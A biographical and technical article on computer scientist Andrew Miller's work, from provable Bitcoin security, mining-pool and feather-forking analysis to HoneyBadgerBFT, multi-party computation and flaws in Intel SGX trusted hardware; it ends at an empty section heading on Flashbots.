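# Andrew Miller's career, from cryptocurrency security to AI agents in trusted hardware

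## Andrew Miller's posts and the ideas behind the work

Andrew Miller is a computer scientist who works on the security of cryptocurrencies, digital money that runs on an open network of computers with no bank in charge. Miller earned a doctorate from the University of Maryland in 2016, then joined the faculty of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (UIUC). Miller also helps lead the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), an academic research consortium, and since 2023 has worked with Flashbots, a research and development organisation that studies how Ethereum transactions are ordered and added to blocks. Most of this work concerns what people must take on trust when other people's computers handle their money or secrets.

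### From computer vision to cryptocurrencies

Miller studied surveillance video before turning to cryptocurrency. The first paper on Miller's UIUC homepage, from 2007, is on that subject and was part of the work for a master's degree in computer science at the University of Central Florida (the homepage gives no year for the degree). The next papers were on landing a drone by matching camera images and steering a driverless vehicle through a road junction. VizWiz (2010), about a system that answered questions about pictures in nearly real time, and a 2011 study of full-body dance games both won best-paper awards. One of the last Central Florida items, an April 2014 technical report with Joseph LaViola, presents a mathematical model of Bitcoin.

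By then Miller was publishing with computer scientists at Maryland. Miller's doctoral thesis, *Provable Security for Cryptocurrencies* (Miller, 2016), is dated 29 July 2016, and Jonathan Katz and Elaine Shi co-chaired the committee. In the acknowledgements, Miller thanks LaViola and Mubarak Shah at Central Florida, and credits "Greg Maxwell and Zooko" with Miller's first lessons in applied cryptography. Both were figures in the cryptocurrency world, and Zooko Wilcox went on to run the company behind Zcash. The thesis won Maryland's Larry S. Davis Doctoral Dissertation Award. In the same years Miller taught an online Bitcoin course with three colleagues, and a textbook followed in July 2016.

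Miller began teaching at Illinois that autumn with a course on cryptocurrency security. Seven years later the university promoted Miller from assistant to associate professor with tenure. Wyllie (2023) announced the promotion on 28 September 2023 in *ECE faculty level up with new promotions*. Miller also directed the university's Decentralized Systems Lab. While at Illinois, Miller received a Distinguished Reviewer Award from the IEEE Security and Privacy conference (2018), the department's Everitt fellowship (2022) and a CAREER award from the US National Science Foundation, which paid for work on computing with private data.

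Miller took on two outside posts early in that period. One was at IC3, which brings together faculty from universities including Cornell, Carnegie Mellon, ETH Zurich and Illinois and is based at Cornell Tech in New York. He was an associate director there by March 2017, when CoinDesk (2017) gave him that title in its report on the new Zcash Foundation. He became the Foundation's first chair and president. Zcash is a cryptocurrency whose network went live in October 2016. It can hide the details of a payment using zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

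The Foundation was promoted as independent from the start, although it was funded by the people it was meant to be independent of. According to IBTimes UK's *Announcing the Zcash Foundation and its board of directors*, the endowment was 273,000 coins, then worth almost $13 million, to be paid over the first four years of mining. The coins came from the Founders' Reward, including half of Wilcox's own share. Wilcox described the new board as a shift of power, "because I have no power over the foundation".

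Miller joined Flashbots in 2023. In a talk that June, *SUAVE smart contract programming model*, he said he had "recently joined" the team and called the work a sabbatical project (Miller, 2023). His promotion at Illinois became public three months later.

### Present posts and outside ties

The most recent dated evidence of a current post is from 20 October 2026, when Leisten (2026), in *Zcash Foundation Names David Campbell Executive Director*, quoted Miller as chair of the Zcash Foundation's board. Board members are unpaid volunteers, according to the community wiki ZecHub. It is less clear whether Miller has been chair continuously since 2017, since some descriptions from the years between use only "board member".

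Miller's current position at Illinois is unclear. The homepage gives the title associate professor, but it is undated and the newest course on it is from autumn 2022. The Decentralized Systems Lab, which takes no new students, lists Miller as an adjunct associate professor on a page that is also undated. In May 2026 a story from the public radio station WGLT, *Canvas breach highlights growing risks of digital dependence in higher education* (2026), described Miller as a University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign computer scientist. Three months later *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Miller co-wrote, listed Miller's affiliations as IC3 and "Teleport; Flashbots(X)", but not Illinois. None of these sources records a departure from the university, and the survey is weak evidence of one because academics often sign a paper with the affiliation under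 which they did the work.

Teleport is a Flashbots [X] project for giving a program limited use of an online account. Miller had joined by December 2024, when the podcast host Habibian (2024) introduced Miller as "working on product at Teleport" in *Andrew Miller on TEEs, account delegation, research, and the early days*. Miller's undated slide deck, *Privacy Preserving Smart Contracts… >10yrs in*, lists Cycles alongside UIUC and Flashbots.

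Miller has also advised companies and foundations whose products are in the same field as the research. The homepage lists the Zcash company (2015 to 2017), Tezos, the Oasis Foundation and SmartContract, but doesn't show which of the last three roles are current. A chapter of the 2016 thesis formalises a simplified Zcash, and Miller was advising the Zcash company when it appeared. That role ended in the year Miller became chair of a foundation meant to be independent of the company. In the 2023 talk, Miller named Oasis as one of the platforms whose developers already know how to program with privacy in mind. Miller disclosed all of these roles. They don't affect whether a proof is correct, but they matter when Miller gives a judgement, for instance on which technology deserves more use.

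### One payment, several computers

Suppose Ada has ten coins and wants to pay Ben with them. A coin is only an entry in a record, so Ada could then try to send the same ten to Cleo. A bank solves this by keeping the only record and refusing the second payment, but Ben has to trust the bank not to tamper with the record, to serve everyone and to stay open.

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers keep in agreement without a central operator. The computers group transactions into blocks, each containing a hash of the previous block. A hash is a short number that changes if anyone alters the data used to compute it, so tampering with an old payment would invalidate every later block. Ada approves the payment with a digital signature, which requires a private key that only she has, so the computers cannot invent a payment from her. They can still disagree about whether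 she paid Ben or Cleo first, and Ben has to trust that enough of them follow the rules.

How many are enough depends on the consensus protocol, the procedure by which computers agree on one record even if some of them fail or cheat. Take four computers that know one another, and let a payment count once three have voted for it. For both of Ada's payments to count there would have to be six votes from four computers, so at least two computers would have to vote twice. If only one of them cheats, the trick fails. With two cheats it can succeed: both vote for both payments, and each honest computer, having heard of a different payment first, supplies a third vote. Ben is relying on whoever drew up the list of four, and on there being no more than one cheat among them. (Keeping the system moving when messages arrive late takes a good deal more machinery.)

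Bitcoin has no such list. Anyone can join under any number of names, so a vote by name would hand the record to whoever made up the most names. Bitcoin uses proof of work instead, a puzzle that is costly to solve and cheap to check, to decide who adds the next block. In the notation of Miller's thesis, a computer has to find a number r such that

H(puz ‖ m ‖ r) < 2^(−d).

Here puz comes from the solution to the previous puzzle, and m is a digest of the solver's public keys and the new transactions, including Ada's payment. H is a hash function with outputs between 0 and 1, and d sets the difficulty. The only known way to solve the puzzle is to try one r after another, which takes about 2^d evaluations of H on average, while checking an answer takes one. The network adjusts d so that the competing computers, called miners, find a solution roughly every ten minutes. When Miller wrote, the winner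 collected about 25 new bitcoins.

Miners treat the longest chain of solutions as the true record. To take back the payment to Ben, Ada would have to start a rival chain from a point before it and overtake everyone else. Say Ada controls a share q of all the computing power, less than half, and let a be the chance of ever making up a gap of one block. Either Ada finds the next block, with probability q, or the others do and Ada has two blocks to make up:

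a = q + (1 − q)a².

The solution that applies is a = q/(1 − q), and the chance of making up z blocks is a^z. With a tenth of the power and six blocks to recover, Ada succeeds about once in 530,000 tries. With half the power or more, she is certain to succeed eventually. So Ben can ignore names, but he must trust that the miners with most of the computing power follow the rules. Miller states that assumption in the thesis and concedes that real miners are prone to collusion.

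Miller sees limits to distributing trust. In spring 2026 a cyberattack on Canvas, an online learning platform, hit nearly 9,000 schools and other institutions, and a colleague at Illinois argued for running such software locally. Miller told WGLT that universities like Illinois have excellent IT staff but that for others "it may be better to rely on vendors".

Ada may want to attach conditions to the payment. She could do this with a smart contract, a program stored and run on a blockchain that can hold funds and pay them out by its own rules. Ada could lock the ten coins in a contract that pays Ben when a parcel arrives and refunds her after thirty days if it does not. Neither of them can then back out. Both now depend on the code, because a payment caused by a bug still goes through, and on whoever reports that the parcel arrived. Allen and colleagues make the same point about oracles,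 the components that fetch outside data for a contract, noting that an oracle can show that a weather report came from a particular website but not that it rained.

In the examples so far, any computer that checks the payment can see what Ada owns. Multi-party computation (MPC) is cryptography that lets several parties compute a result together without seeing each other's secret inputs. Suppose Ada has 37 coins this time, and splits that number into 61, 12 and 64, which add up to 37 if counting restarts at 0 after 99. She gives one number to each of three servers, then splits the payment of 10 in the same way, into 5, 80 and 25. Each server subtracts its second number from its first, which leaves 56, 32 and 39. Added the same way, these make 27, the new balance. No server has received 37, 10 or 27. Checking that Ada has enough coins for the payment is harder, since the servers must exchange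 messages to compare numbers that none of them holds.

Ada's privacy now depends on the servers not pooling their numbers. In this toy version, all three would have to collude to break it, but a single server that sends a false value or goes offline spoils the sum. Practical systems set a threshold between one server and all of them. Miller said in the 2023 talk that breaking into one node yields nothing useful unless the attacker also breaks into some number of others.

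A trusted execution environment (TEE) offers privacy on a single machine by running programs in a protected part of the processor, designed so that the machine's operator can neither read nor alter them. Ada encrypts the payment and sends it in, and the program inside decrypts it, updates the balance and publishes only what its rules allow. This is far quicker than passing messages between servers, but Ada has to trust the company that designed the chip and anyone with physical access to it. Miller told the 2023 audience that attackers can exploit some of the known flaws in SGX, Intel's TEE, remotely through software, while others require physical access. Both kinds matter if anyone may run a machine. Miller's compromise was to admit only approved cloud companies, which would be unlikely to cheat because they would lose lucrative customers if caught. Relying on that incentive is reasonable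 for a payment of ten coins.

Ada also needs to know that there is a TEE at the other end, running the right program. Remote attestation provides a signed statement, traceable to the chip maker, of which code a TEE is running. The processor computes a hash of the program as it loads. The program creates a pair of keys inside the TEE, and the chip signs the hash together with the public key. Ada checks that the signature leads back to the manufacturer, compares the hash with that of the published source code, and only then encrypts the payment to that public key. The attestation only identifies the program, so Ada still has to read the code, or trust someone who has read it, to judge whether the program is trustworthy. Anyone who extracts a signing key from a chip can forge such statements, and the operator can always shut the machine down. A blockchain copes much better with shutdowns because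 it runs on many computers, which is one reason to combine the methods. In the undated slides Miller calls them complementary and expects applications to need a TEE alongside the cryptography.

If the program in the TEE creates the private key for Ada's coins and never releases it, even Ada can spend them only in the ways the program permits. An account is under exclusive control when only one program, and no human, holds the secrets that operate it. Exclusive control depends on all the same assumptions about the chip, its maker and the code. In October 2024, Miller and others set out to prove exclusive control for TEE_HEE, an AI agent with its own X account and Ethereum wallet.

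## Proving cryptocurrencies secure: the Maryland doctorate and the Princeton textbook

Cryptographers call a system provably secure when they have specified what an attacker can do, defined what counts as a break, and proved that any break would violate a stated assumption, such as that a hash function has no shortcuts. The proof covers only attackers who fit this model, so its value depends on how well the model matches the real system.

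Bitcoin ran for its first five years without such a proof. Its pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, had calculated the odds for one attack, in which the attacker races to build a longer chain. Researchers also lacked a formal specification, and had to piece the rules together from a partly outdated white paper, the reference software, forum posts and chat logs. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a 2015 survey by Bonneau, Miller and colleagues, describes two unhelpful attitudes. Some enthusiasts held that Bitcoin "works in practice, but not in theory" and scolded researchers for missing it. Some security researchers stayed away because Bitcoin's stability seemed to rest on social and economic factors that nobody could model. Bonneau, Miller and colleagues answered the enthusiasts that six good years prove little about a system whose rewards, users and politics are bound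 to change.

### Agreement among strangers

Older consensus protocols count votes from a fixed list of participants, but Bitcoin has no such list. In *Anonymous Byzantine Consensus from Moderately-Hard Puzzles*, LaViola and Miller (2014) modelled Bitcoin as a set of computers without names that can only broadcast to everyone. They proved that these computers reach agreement, except with negligible probability, when the faulty ones are less than half the network. The time this takes depends on the faulty computers' relative power, not on the number of participants.

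In his thesis, supervised by Jonathan Katz and Elaine Shi, Miller uses a version of this result as the bottom layer of a complete cryptocurrency. The attacker in his model can read every message as soon as someone sends it, choose the order of delivery, insert its own messages ahead of honest ones, and send a message to only some computers. It cannot delay an honest message beyond a fixed limit.

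In place of Bitcoin's particular puzzle, Miller uses a general definition, the "scratch-off puzzle", named after lottery tickets. Many people working separately must be able to search for a solution without duplicating much effort. A solution to one puzzle must not help with another, and the best attacker may work at most γ times as fast as an honest miner. If n equally powerful computers take part and the attacker controls f of them, agreement holds when

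2(n − f) / (γn) > 1.

With no shortcuts (γ = 1), the attacker must control less than half the power. If the attacker had a method 25% faster, the limit would drop to 37.5%.

The proof works by counting solutions, as the earlier example with four computers did with votes. In Miller's simplified protocol, every solution in a chain endorses the same value, so chains for rival values have no solutions in common. Miller picks a stopping time at which, almost certainly, every honest computer holds a chain of at least x solutions and the whole network has found fewer than 2x. Two rival chains of length x would need 2x solutions between them, so all the honest computers must hold the same value. Such a stopping time exists because honest miners find more than half of all solutions. They need some margin because miners waste effort on an old block until they hear of the next one.

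The theorem's numbers are too large for a shop to use in deciding how long to wait. Nakamoto estimated that if an attacker has a tenth of the power, a merchant who waits for five blocks runs a risk below 0.1%. (Unlike the sum for Ada's payment, that estimate allows for blocks the attacker finds in secret while the merchant waits.) Miller's proof requires about 340 solutions for the same risk. Miller had not tried to optimise the figure, and the gap probably reflects the proof technique more than any weakness in Bitcoin.

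Miller's protocol also stops and outputs an answer, which Bitcoin never does. Garay and colleagues (2015), in *The Bitcoin Backbone Protocol*, stayed closer to the real system. Their proof also assumes that the attacker has less than half the computing power, and they found that the safe share shrinks as the network becomes less synchronized. Pass, Seeman and shelat (2016) analyzed delayed messages in *Analysis of the Blockchain Protocol in Asynchronous Networks*. In his thesis, Miller claims the first security proof of Bitcoin against arbitrary attackers. The 2015 survey, which Miller co-wrote, credits LaViola and Miller alongside Garay's group.

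Miller's proof assumes that the miners who control most of the computing power follow the rules. It does not show that they have a reason to do so, and the thesis leaves that as an open problem.

### A puzzle that lets hired miners steal

A miner with a millionth of the network's power would wait about 19 years, on average, to find a block, so most miners join pools and split the rewards. The pool's operator prepares a block that pays the operator, and members prove they are working on it by submitting "shares", solutions that fall just short of the real difficulty. Members hash the operator's key as part of the block, so one who finds a real solution cannot redirect the money. This lets an operator safely hire thousands of strangers, and in mid-2014 one pool, GHash.IO, passed half of Bitcoin's total mining power.

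Miller, Shi, Katz and Ahmed Kosba designed a puzzle that removes the operator's protection. Mining with it takes three steps:

1. The miner generates a batch of secret random strings and computes one hash that commits to all of them. (The method is a Merkle tree, which hashes the strings in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single value remains.)
2. For each attempt the miner picks a random number. A hash of that number selects some of the strings, and the miner hashes those to see whether the result falls below the target. The payee plays no part in this step.
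3. After a success, the miner names a payee. A hash of the payee's details selects a further set of strings, and the miner must reveal any quarter of them.

A hired worker needs many of the strings to make attempts quickly. If the worker knows a third of them and the third step selects 40, the worker will know about 13 of those and needs only 10 to name a new payee. The operator can hold back more strings, but must then help with so many attempts that there is little point in hiring anyone. Miller proves that if the operator does less than a tenth of the effective work, a dishonest worker's chance of getting a redirected solution is at least about 45% of the pool's chance of winning. The operator may also have a valid solution, in which case the two race to publish.

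That version is only "weakly" nonoutsourceable, because the operator might identify a worker who steals a solution. An operator could tell each worker to start every random number with a particular prefix, recognise the prefix in a stolen solution, and sue the worker. In the strong version, the worker publishes an encrypted solution with a zero-knowledge proof that it is valid, so nobody can trace it to the pool.

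The proof takes extra computing, so Miller lets honest miners publish a plain solution instead. Even a plain solution must include all the revealed strings and their Merkle proofs, whereas a Bitcoin solution needs one short number. The strong version also depends on an honest setup, because anyone who kept the secret half of the encryption key could decrypt stolen solutions and expose the thieves.

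The economic objections are harder to answer. *Bitcoin and Cryptocurrency Technologies* (Narayanan, Bonneau and colleagues, 2016), the textbook Miller co-wrote, points out that without pools, swings in income would make mining infeasible for many small miners. Breaking up the pools could leave mining to the few firms that can bear the risk. The puzzle also has no effect on a company that owns all its machines, because it doesn't hire strangers to mine for it. No major currency adopted the design. Bitcoin kept its original puzzle and its pools, and the thesis mentions only some smaller currencies that had built or planned their own weaker versions.

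### Mining by storing files

Miller designed Permacoin with Shi, Katz, Ari Juels and Bryan Parno to address the energy wasted by Bitcoin mining. Bitcoin was paying miners over $1 million a day. Miller estimated that if they spent about that much on electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, they were using more than 400 megawatts, the output of a small gas power plant. Permacoin would have them store pieces of a large public archive instead.

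Someone first encodes the archive with enough redundancy that a subset of the pieces can restore the whole. A hash of each miner's public key determines which pieces that miner stores. Each attempt at the puzzle is a long chain of lookups. A hash selects the first stored piece, and the miner hashes that piece's contents together with secret strings like those in the nonoutsourceable puzzle to find the next one. The attempt succeeds if the last hash falls below the target.

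The chain discourages miners from renting cloud storage, because they cannot request a piece until the previous one has arrived. At 45 milliseconds a round trip, 6,000 lookups take four and a half minutes, almost half of Bitcoin's target time for a block. A local drive finishes in well under a second. Miller calculated that beyond about 4,000 lookups a home drive would be cheaper even if bandwidth were free. A miner could move the whole operation to the cloud, but would have to hand over the secrets that control the reward, and Miller assumes that a substantial fraction of miners would refuse.

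A currency based on Permacoin would need someone to choose the archive. Its blocks would also be large, because a solution includes every piece the miner looked up. With 6,000 lookups of 64 bytes each, those pieces take up 384,000 bytes, not counting the proofs. Miners would still compete by buying equipment, which Miller estimates costs more than the electricity when mining on a home drive. No major currency adopted Permacoin either.

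### Contracts with private inputs

The last part of the thesis covers smart contracts. Miller treats a blockchain as a third party that people can trust to be correct and available, but not to keep a secret. Every computer on the network sees what a contract does, which rules out even ordinary uses such as sealed-bid auctions.

Hawk, which Miller built with Kosba, Shi and others, adds privacy. A programmer writes the contract, and Hawk's compiler turns it into a protocol in which participants hide their inputs and use zero-knowledge proofs to show that the result is right. To define "secure", the thesis describes an imaginary, perfectly trustworthy party that does the same job, then proves that any attack on the real protocol would also work against that party. In the rock-paper-scissors example, only the two players and a manager learn the outcome. If someone cheats, the honest participants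 receive compensation from deposits. Deposits cannot stop a manager from revealing what they learned, so privacy still depends on the manager's discretion.

### How a fifth of the miners could censor a payment

In the forum post *Feather-fork*, Miller showed how a minority might give other miners a reason to break the rules. Suppose a pool with 20% of the computing power wants to freeze somebody's coins. It announces that it will try to replace any block containing a payment from that person, but will give up once the rest of the network has added one block on top. A threat never to build on a chain containing such a payment would fail, because the other 80% would carry on and leave the pool on a branch that nobody else was extending.

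To succeed, the pool must find two blocks before everyone else finds one. The chance is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, which matches the textbook's figure. Another miner who includes the payment therefore faces a 4% risk of losing the whole block, an expected loss of one bitcoin at the 25-bitcoin reward of the time. According to Bonneau and colleagues, fees had never exceeded 1–2% of mining revenue, which puts all the fees in a typical block at half a bitcoin or less. A miner who cares only about income will leave the payment out unless its fee is more than about one bitcoin.

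The pool can increase the pressure by giving up after two blocks instead of one. It then also wins if it finds three blocks while the others find one, which raises its chance of winning to about 5.3%. The miner who would have confirmed the payment now also risks losing a block, and so hesitates. Miller argues that if every miner reasoned this way, none would include the payment at any fee.

The pool loses nothing while other miners obey the threat. When someone defies it, the pool wastes its work about 24 times out of 25, so the threat works only if other miners believe the pool will fork. They also have to choose blocks by expected profit. Miller conceded that the attack fails if more than half the network runs the standard software, which builds on any valid block, and according to the textbook the vast majority of miners did so at the time. Feather-forking does not contradict the thesis's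 theorem, but it shows how a network could lose its honest majority without anyone buying half the machines.

### The survey, the course and the textbook

The survey and the textbook share most of their authors. The survey, published in May 2015, was for researchers. It split Bitcoin into transactions, consensus and network, so that readers could judge a proposed change to one part without rethinking the others. It set out five properties of a stable consensus protocol and concluded that an honest majority secures all of them except fairness, which means that miners earn in proportion to their computing power. A miner with more than a third of the power can earn extra by keeping new blocks secret for a while. Nobody knew whether Bitcoin would stay stable as mining rewards declined, or if miners colluded.

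The textbook developed alongside an online course that Miller taught in 2014 and 2015 with Joseph Bonneau and Princeton's Arvind Narayanan and Edward Felten. Steven Goldfeder, then a doctoral student at Princeton, was the book's fifth author, and Jeremy Clark, another of the survey's authors, wrote the preface. The book assumes some programming and basic computer science, and covers how Bitcoin works, mining, anonymity, regulation and rival currencies.

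According to its website, the textbook *Bitcoin and Cryptocurrency Technologies* has been used in more than 120 courses, including ones at Stanford, Berkeley and Cornell, as well as Miller's first course at Illinois. It was runner-up for a 2017 PROSE Award from the Association of American Publishers and has been translated into Chinese and Japanese.

The explanations are less dated than the figures. The market shares of mining pools are from 2014 and 2015, and Ethereum stopped using mining in 2022. Three halvings have cut Bitcoin's block reward from 25 bitcoins to 3.125, so the feather-forking pool's threat now amounts to about an eighth of a bitcoin. The authors expected fees to replace the reward eventually, but said that how miners would then behave was an open question.

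Miller's share of the writing is hard to establish because the website does not list who wrote each chapter. The chapters' subjects give some indication, as the mining chapter explains feather-forking and a later one discusses whether a new kind of puzzle could eliminate mining pools.

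## Illinois, IC3 and Flashbots: from shared computation to trusted hardware

At Illinois, Miller turned from open networks like Bitcoin to fixed groups of servers, run by organisations that know who the other members are but don't trust them. Miller, Xia and colleagues (2016) wrote *The Honey Badger of BFT Protocols* with two kinds of group in mind, banks that settle payments together and committees that a larger open network might pick at random. BFT stands for Byzantine fault tolerance, the ability to keep working when some members fail or cheat in any way.

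### Agreement without a clock

Most protocols for such groups rely on timeouts. In PBFT, the classic example, a leader proposes the next batch of transactions, and the other servers replace the leader if nothing happens for a while. Miller and colleagues described a network in which this method fails. One server has crashed, and the network is slow whenever a working server leads but becomes fast when the crashed server's turn comes. PBFT waits longer after each failure, but an adversary can always lengthen the delays to match. When they simulated this network, the PBFT servers kept requesting new leaders and never got one.

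HoneyBadgerBFT has no leader and no timeouts. It assumes only that messages between honest servers arrive eventually, and it tolerates f faulty servers out of at least 3f + 1, or 33 out of 100. The limit exists because nobody can tell a crashed server from a slow one. Since 33 servers may have crashed, a server can never safely wait for more than 67 replies. Any two groups of 67 share at least 34 servers, at least one of them honest, so, as in the earlier example with four computers, conflicting answers could both win only if an honest server voted twice.

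The protocol runs in rounds:

1. Each server picks a random sample of transactions from the front of its queue, so that different servers mostly propose different ones. It encrypts the sample in such a way that f + 1 servers must cooperate to decrypt it.
2. The servers send one another their encrypted batches and vote on each one. They accept at least 67 of the 100.
3. Only then do they decrypt the accepted batches and put the transactions in order.

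The encryption prevents censorship because an attacker who controls message delays can influence which batches are left out, but cannot tell which of them contain the payment it wants to block. The servers also generate random coin tosses together for the votes, because a well-known theorem rules out deterministic agreement protocols under these conditions.

Miller and colleagues tested the system on Amazon servers across five continents. It processed more than 20,000 transactions a second with up to 40 servers and more than 1,500 with 104. Visa averaged about 2,000 at the time, and the only earlier implementation of the protocol's central step had reached 0.4. Confirmation was slow, taking almost six minutes in the largest test. All the servers in these tests followed the protocol, and the settings allowed for a quarter of them to be faulty instead of a third. The team also ran up to 16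 servers over Tor, a network that hides users' locations by relaying their traffic. One message took more than five minutes to arrive, yet the system reached 800 transactions a second without retuning.

Faster protocols have followed, including Dumbo, which outperforms HoneyBadgerBFT on wired networks but not on wireless ones, according to *Asynchronous BFT Consensus Made Wireless* (2025). Miller did little further work on consensus.

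### Computing on hidden numbers

Once HoneyBadgerBFT's servers have decrypted a batch, all of them can read it. Miller and his co-authors added private computation in *HoneyBadgerMPC and AsynchroMix* (Lu, Yurek and colleagues, 2019). They objected that in existing MPC software, a single malicious server could see the result and then halt the computation, leaving the other servers without it. This is dangerous in an anonymous messaging service because senders will try again, and the attacker can compare the two attempts.

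In the earlier example of Ada's balance, one missing number made the sum wrong. HoneyBadgerMPC uses Shamir secret sharing, which hides a number as the height at which a curve crosses the vertical axis and gives each server one point on the curve. With 100 servers, 34 correct points can reconstruct the curve, but 33 reveal nothing about the number. The spare points let honest servers recover the number even if 33 others send false points or none.

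Adding hidden numbers is easy, since each server just adds its own shares. Multiplying x by y takes preparation. The servers first create shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product ab. They then publish a − x and b − y, which give nothing away because a and b are random, and use

xy = ab − (a − x)(b − y) − (a − x)y − (b − y)x.

Each server can compute its share of the right-hand side from its existing shares and the two published numbers. If x = 6, y = 7, a = 10 and b = 3, the sum is 30 + 16 − 28 + 24 = 42. Every multiplication uses up one prepared set, so the servers need a large stock.

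As a demonstration, Lu and colleagues shuffled messages so that nobody could tell who had sent which. A hundred servers on five continents took about 20 seconds to shuffle 512 messages and about two minutes to shuffle 4,096. One ordinary computer could do the same job almost instantly. Their method cut the communication to two rounds, but its computation grows with the cube of the number of messages in a batch.

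The preparation could also stop if any server crashed. Lu and colleagues accepted this because the method was faster and the servers could build up a stock when conditions were good. *Dumbo-MPC* (2025) is more critical, saying that HoneyBadgerMPC guarantees a result only in "some implausible optimistic cases". The two descriptions are compatible, because the guarantee holds while the stock lasts, but an attacker who can keep interrupting the preparation may be able to make the stock run out.

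### Why Miller turned to hardware

Miller's CAREER award, worth $500,000 over five years, was meant to make cryptographic tools easier for blockchain developers to use (Gorski, 2020, *Miller receives NSF grant to help blockchain engineers*). Ratel, a project to add MPC to smart contracts, showed how hard that would be. It took nearly three years, and Miller told the podcast Zero Knowledge in 2024 that MPC was so slow and awkward to program that the team kept to very simple applications, such as a trading pool that hid its size and handled trades in batches.

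Miller thought that more work could reduce those problems, but not collusion. If 34 of HoneyBadgerMPC's 100 servers pool their shares, they can read every input and every intermediate result. The servers cannot prove that they haven't done this. Sharing secrets leaves no evidence, unlike breaking a consensus protocol, which leaves two conflicting records. Miller called this "the biggest brick wall" and concluded that TEEs would be necessary even if MPC worked well.

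Miller had long disliked trusted hardware, which had a reputation as a tool for restricting what people could do with their own computers. He recalled thinking it was bad for users and for freedom. His change of mind was less abrupt than it sounds in the interview, because two of his papers on TEEs date from the same years as the MPC work. The University of Illinois' *Published Papers* lists him as a co-author of DelegaTEE (2018), with Sinisa Matetic, Moritz Schneider, Ari Juels and Srdjan Capkun, and of Ekiden (2019), with Raymond Cheng, Fan Zhang, Juels, Dawn Song and others.

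DelegaTEE lets people lend or sell limited use of an online account without handing over the password. The owner gives the login to a program in a TEE, and the program carries out only the requests that the owner's rules allow.

Ekiden runs private smart contracts. TEEs compute on encrypted data, while a blockchain fixes the order of events. A TEE releases the result of a transaction only after checking proof that the blockchain has recorded it. Without that check, the machine's operator could try transactions privately and learn from the results. Song and co-authors later built the Oasis platform from Ekiden.

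### Failures in deployed systems

Miller then co-wrote *SGX.Fail* (van Schaik, Seto et al., 2024), which surveyed known attacks on Intel's SGX. The researchers also extracted the protected keys from two products that depended on SGX. These were Secret Network, a blockchain with private smart contracts, and PowerDVD, the only software licensed to play ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on a PC.

Slow fixes were a large part of the problem. Intel distributes them through motherboard makers, and machine owners often have to install them by hand. Across six manufacturers and six serious flaws, updates took about 52 days after a flaw became public to cover half of the affected product lines. Until then, a developer must either turn away customers or accept machines with a known weakness.

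Secret's machines all held the same master key, so one compromised machine could expose every private transaction since the chain began. The researchers' website, SGX.Fail (*How Stuff Gets eXposed*), gives the timeline. The flaw became public on 9 August 2022. On 1 October, the researchers confirmed that it affected Secret and told its developers, who within days stopped new machines from joining. Intel moved the date when it would stop vouching for unpatched machines from March 2023 to 29 November 2022, or to January for some popular models.

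Secret's developers said they had resolved the issue, according to The Block's *Secret Network says it resolved risk from Intel hardware vulnerability* (2022). That was fair for new machines, which now had to be free of the flaw, but nobody could promise that past transactions were still private. The developers estimated that 4% of the machines that had joined before the freeze were potentially vulnerable, not counting any whose operators had deliberately covered their tracks. Ordinary balances were not at risk of theft from the flaw, because the blockchain's consensus protocol protected them separately. PowerDVD had no comparable fix. The researchers expected it to keep accepting unpatched machines, because few people would update their motherboard's software to watch a film.

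In *SGXonerated* (Jean-Louis, Li et al., 2024), Miller and six colleagues examined what could still go wrong if the chip worked perfectly. They reviewed the code of four platforms and found weaknesses in all of them.

| Platform | What an operator could observe | Did the TEE check the blockchain? | Who could approve new software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | Which stored record a transaction used | No; the developers added a check after the disclosure | The developers alone |
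| Oasis | Which stored record a transaction used | Yes | Required approval on the blockchain |
| Obscuro | Which 4-kilobyte block it used | No; planned before launch | The developers alone; they promised to change this before launch |
| Phala | Which 4-kilobyte page it used | Yes, except for outside databases | Required approval on the blockchain |

Secret was the most affected because it was the only one of the four with applications in real use. Its private tokens were meant to hide balances, amounts and recipients, but the researchers showed that an operator could recover all three. The most popular tokens had handled over a million transactions from about 44,900 senders. Secret lacked the safeguard that Ekiden's designers had built in. Its update process also gave the developers an unintended way to decrypt everything, and they could not prove that they had never used it.

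Secret only partly fixed the problem. Its TEEs now check that the blockchain has recorded a transaction, but Jean-Louis and colleagues noted that an operator could still supply outdated stored data. Recipients also remained exposed. Secret added an option to its token software to access decoy accounts alongside the real one, but gave no guidance on how to choose them.

Miller had co-written the Ekiden paper and advised the Oasis Foundation, so he had a stake in the comparison. The review still does not seem to favour Oasis, since it reports that ordinary tokens moved there unchanged would leak in the same way as Secret's.

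### Using each method to cover for the other

A joint project between Illinois and Cornell Tech responds to these failures. In *Hybridizing Trusted Execution Environments and Secure Multiparty Computation*, Miller and Juels note that running MPC inside TEEs would provide two layers of defence but lose the speed that makes TEEs attractive. They propose combining the two more selectively. A service could run on TEEs and fall back on MPC if the hardware failed. Several TEEs could repeat the same job, so that a mismatch would reveal a compromised machine. TEEs could also speed up the preparation that MPC needs, which was fragile in HoneyBadgerMPC. The system might also hide which TEE has which task, so an attacker would not know which one to target. The intended application is an identity system that connects people's real-world credentials to blockchains.

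Miller described his long-term ideal to Zero Knowledge. Most of the computing would happen on data that stays encrypted, and a group of MPC servers would be needed only to decrypt the results. Those servers would run in TEEs to stop them colluding, so an attacker would have to defeat the hardware on enough servers to reach the decryption threshold. One flaw could affect every server at once if they all used the same kind of chip, so Miller hoped for chips that outsiders could check and that came from several makers. He did not expect better cryptography to make hardware unnecessary. Some applications need a step that nobody can undo, and he argued that no cryptographic protocol can provide one without outside help.

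Cycles, another project Miller has worked on, uses the two methods for different purposes. Suppose one firm owes a second €100, the second owes a third €100, and the third owes the first €80. Each can cut its debt by €80 without moving any cash, but finding this loop of debts requires access to the invoices. Cycles finds the loop inside a TEE and uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that the cancellation leaves nobody worse off. If the chip failed, the invoices might leak, but the proof would still protect the firms' money.

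Juels also worked with Miller on Permacoin, DelegaTEE and Ekiden. Both of their universities belong to the research consortium IC3, where Miller was still an associate director in December 2024, according to Habibian. Miller listed both Illinois and IC3 as his affiliations on the *SGXonerated* paper, and at an IC3 summer hackathon he and others worked on hiding which records Secret's contracts access.

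### The case for TEEs at Flashbots

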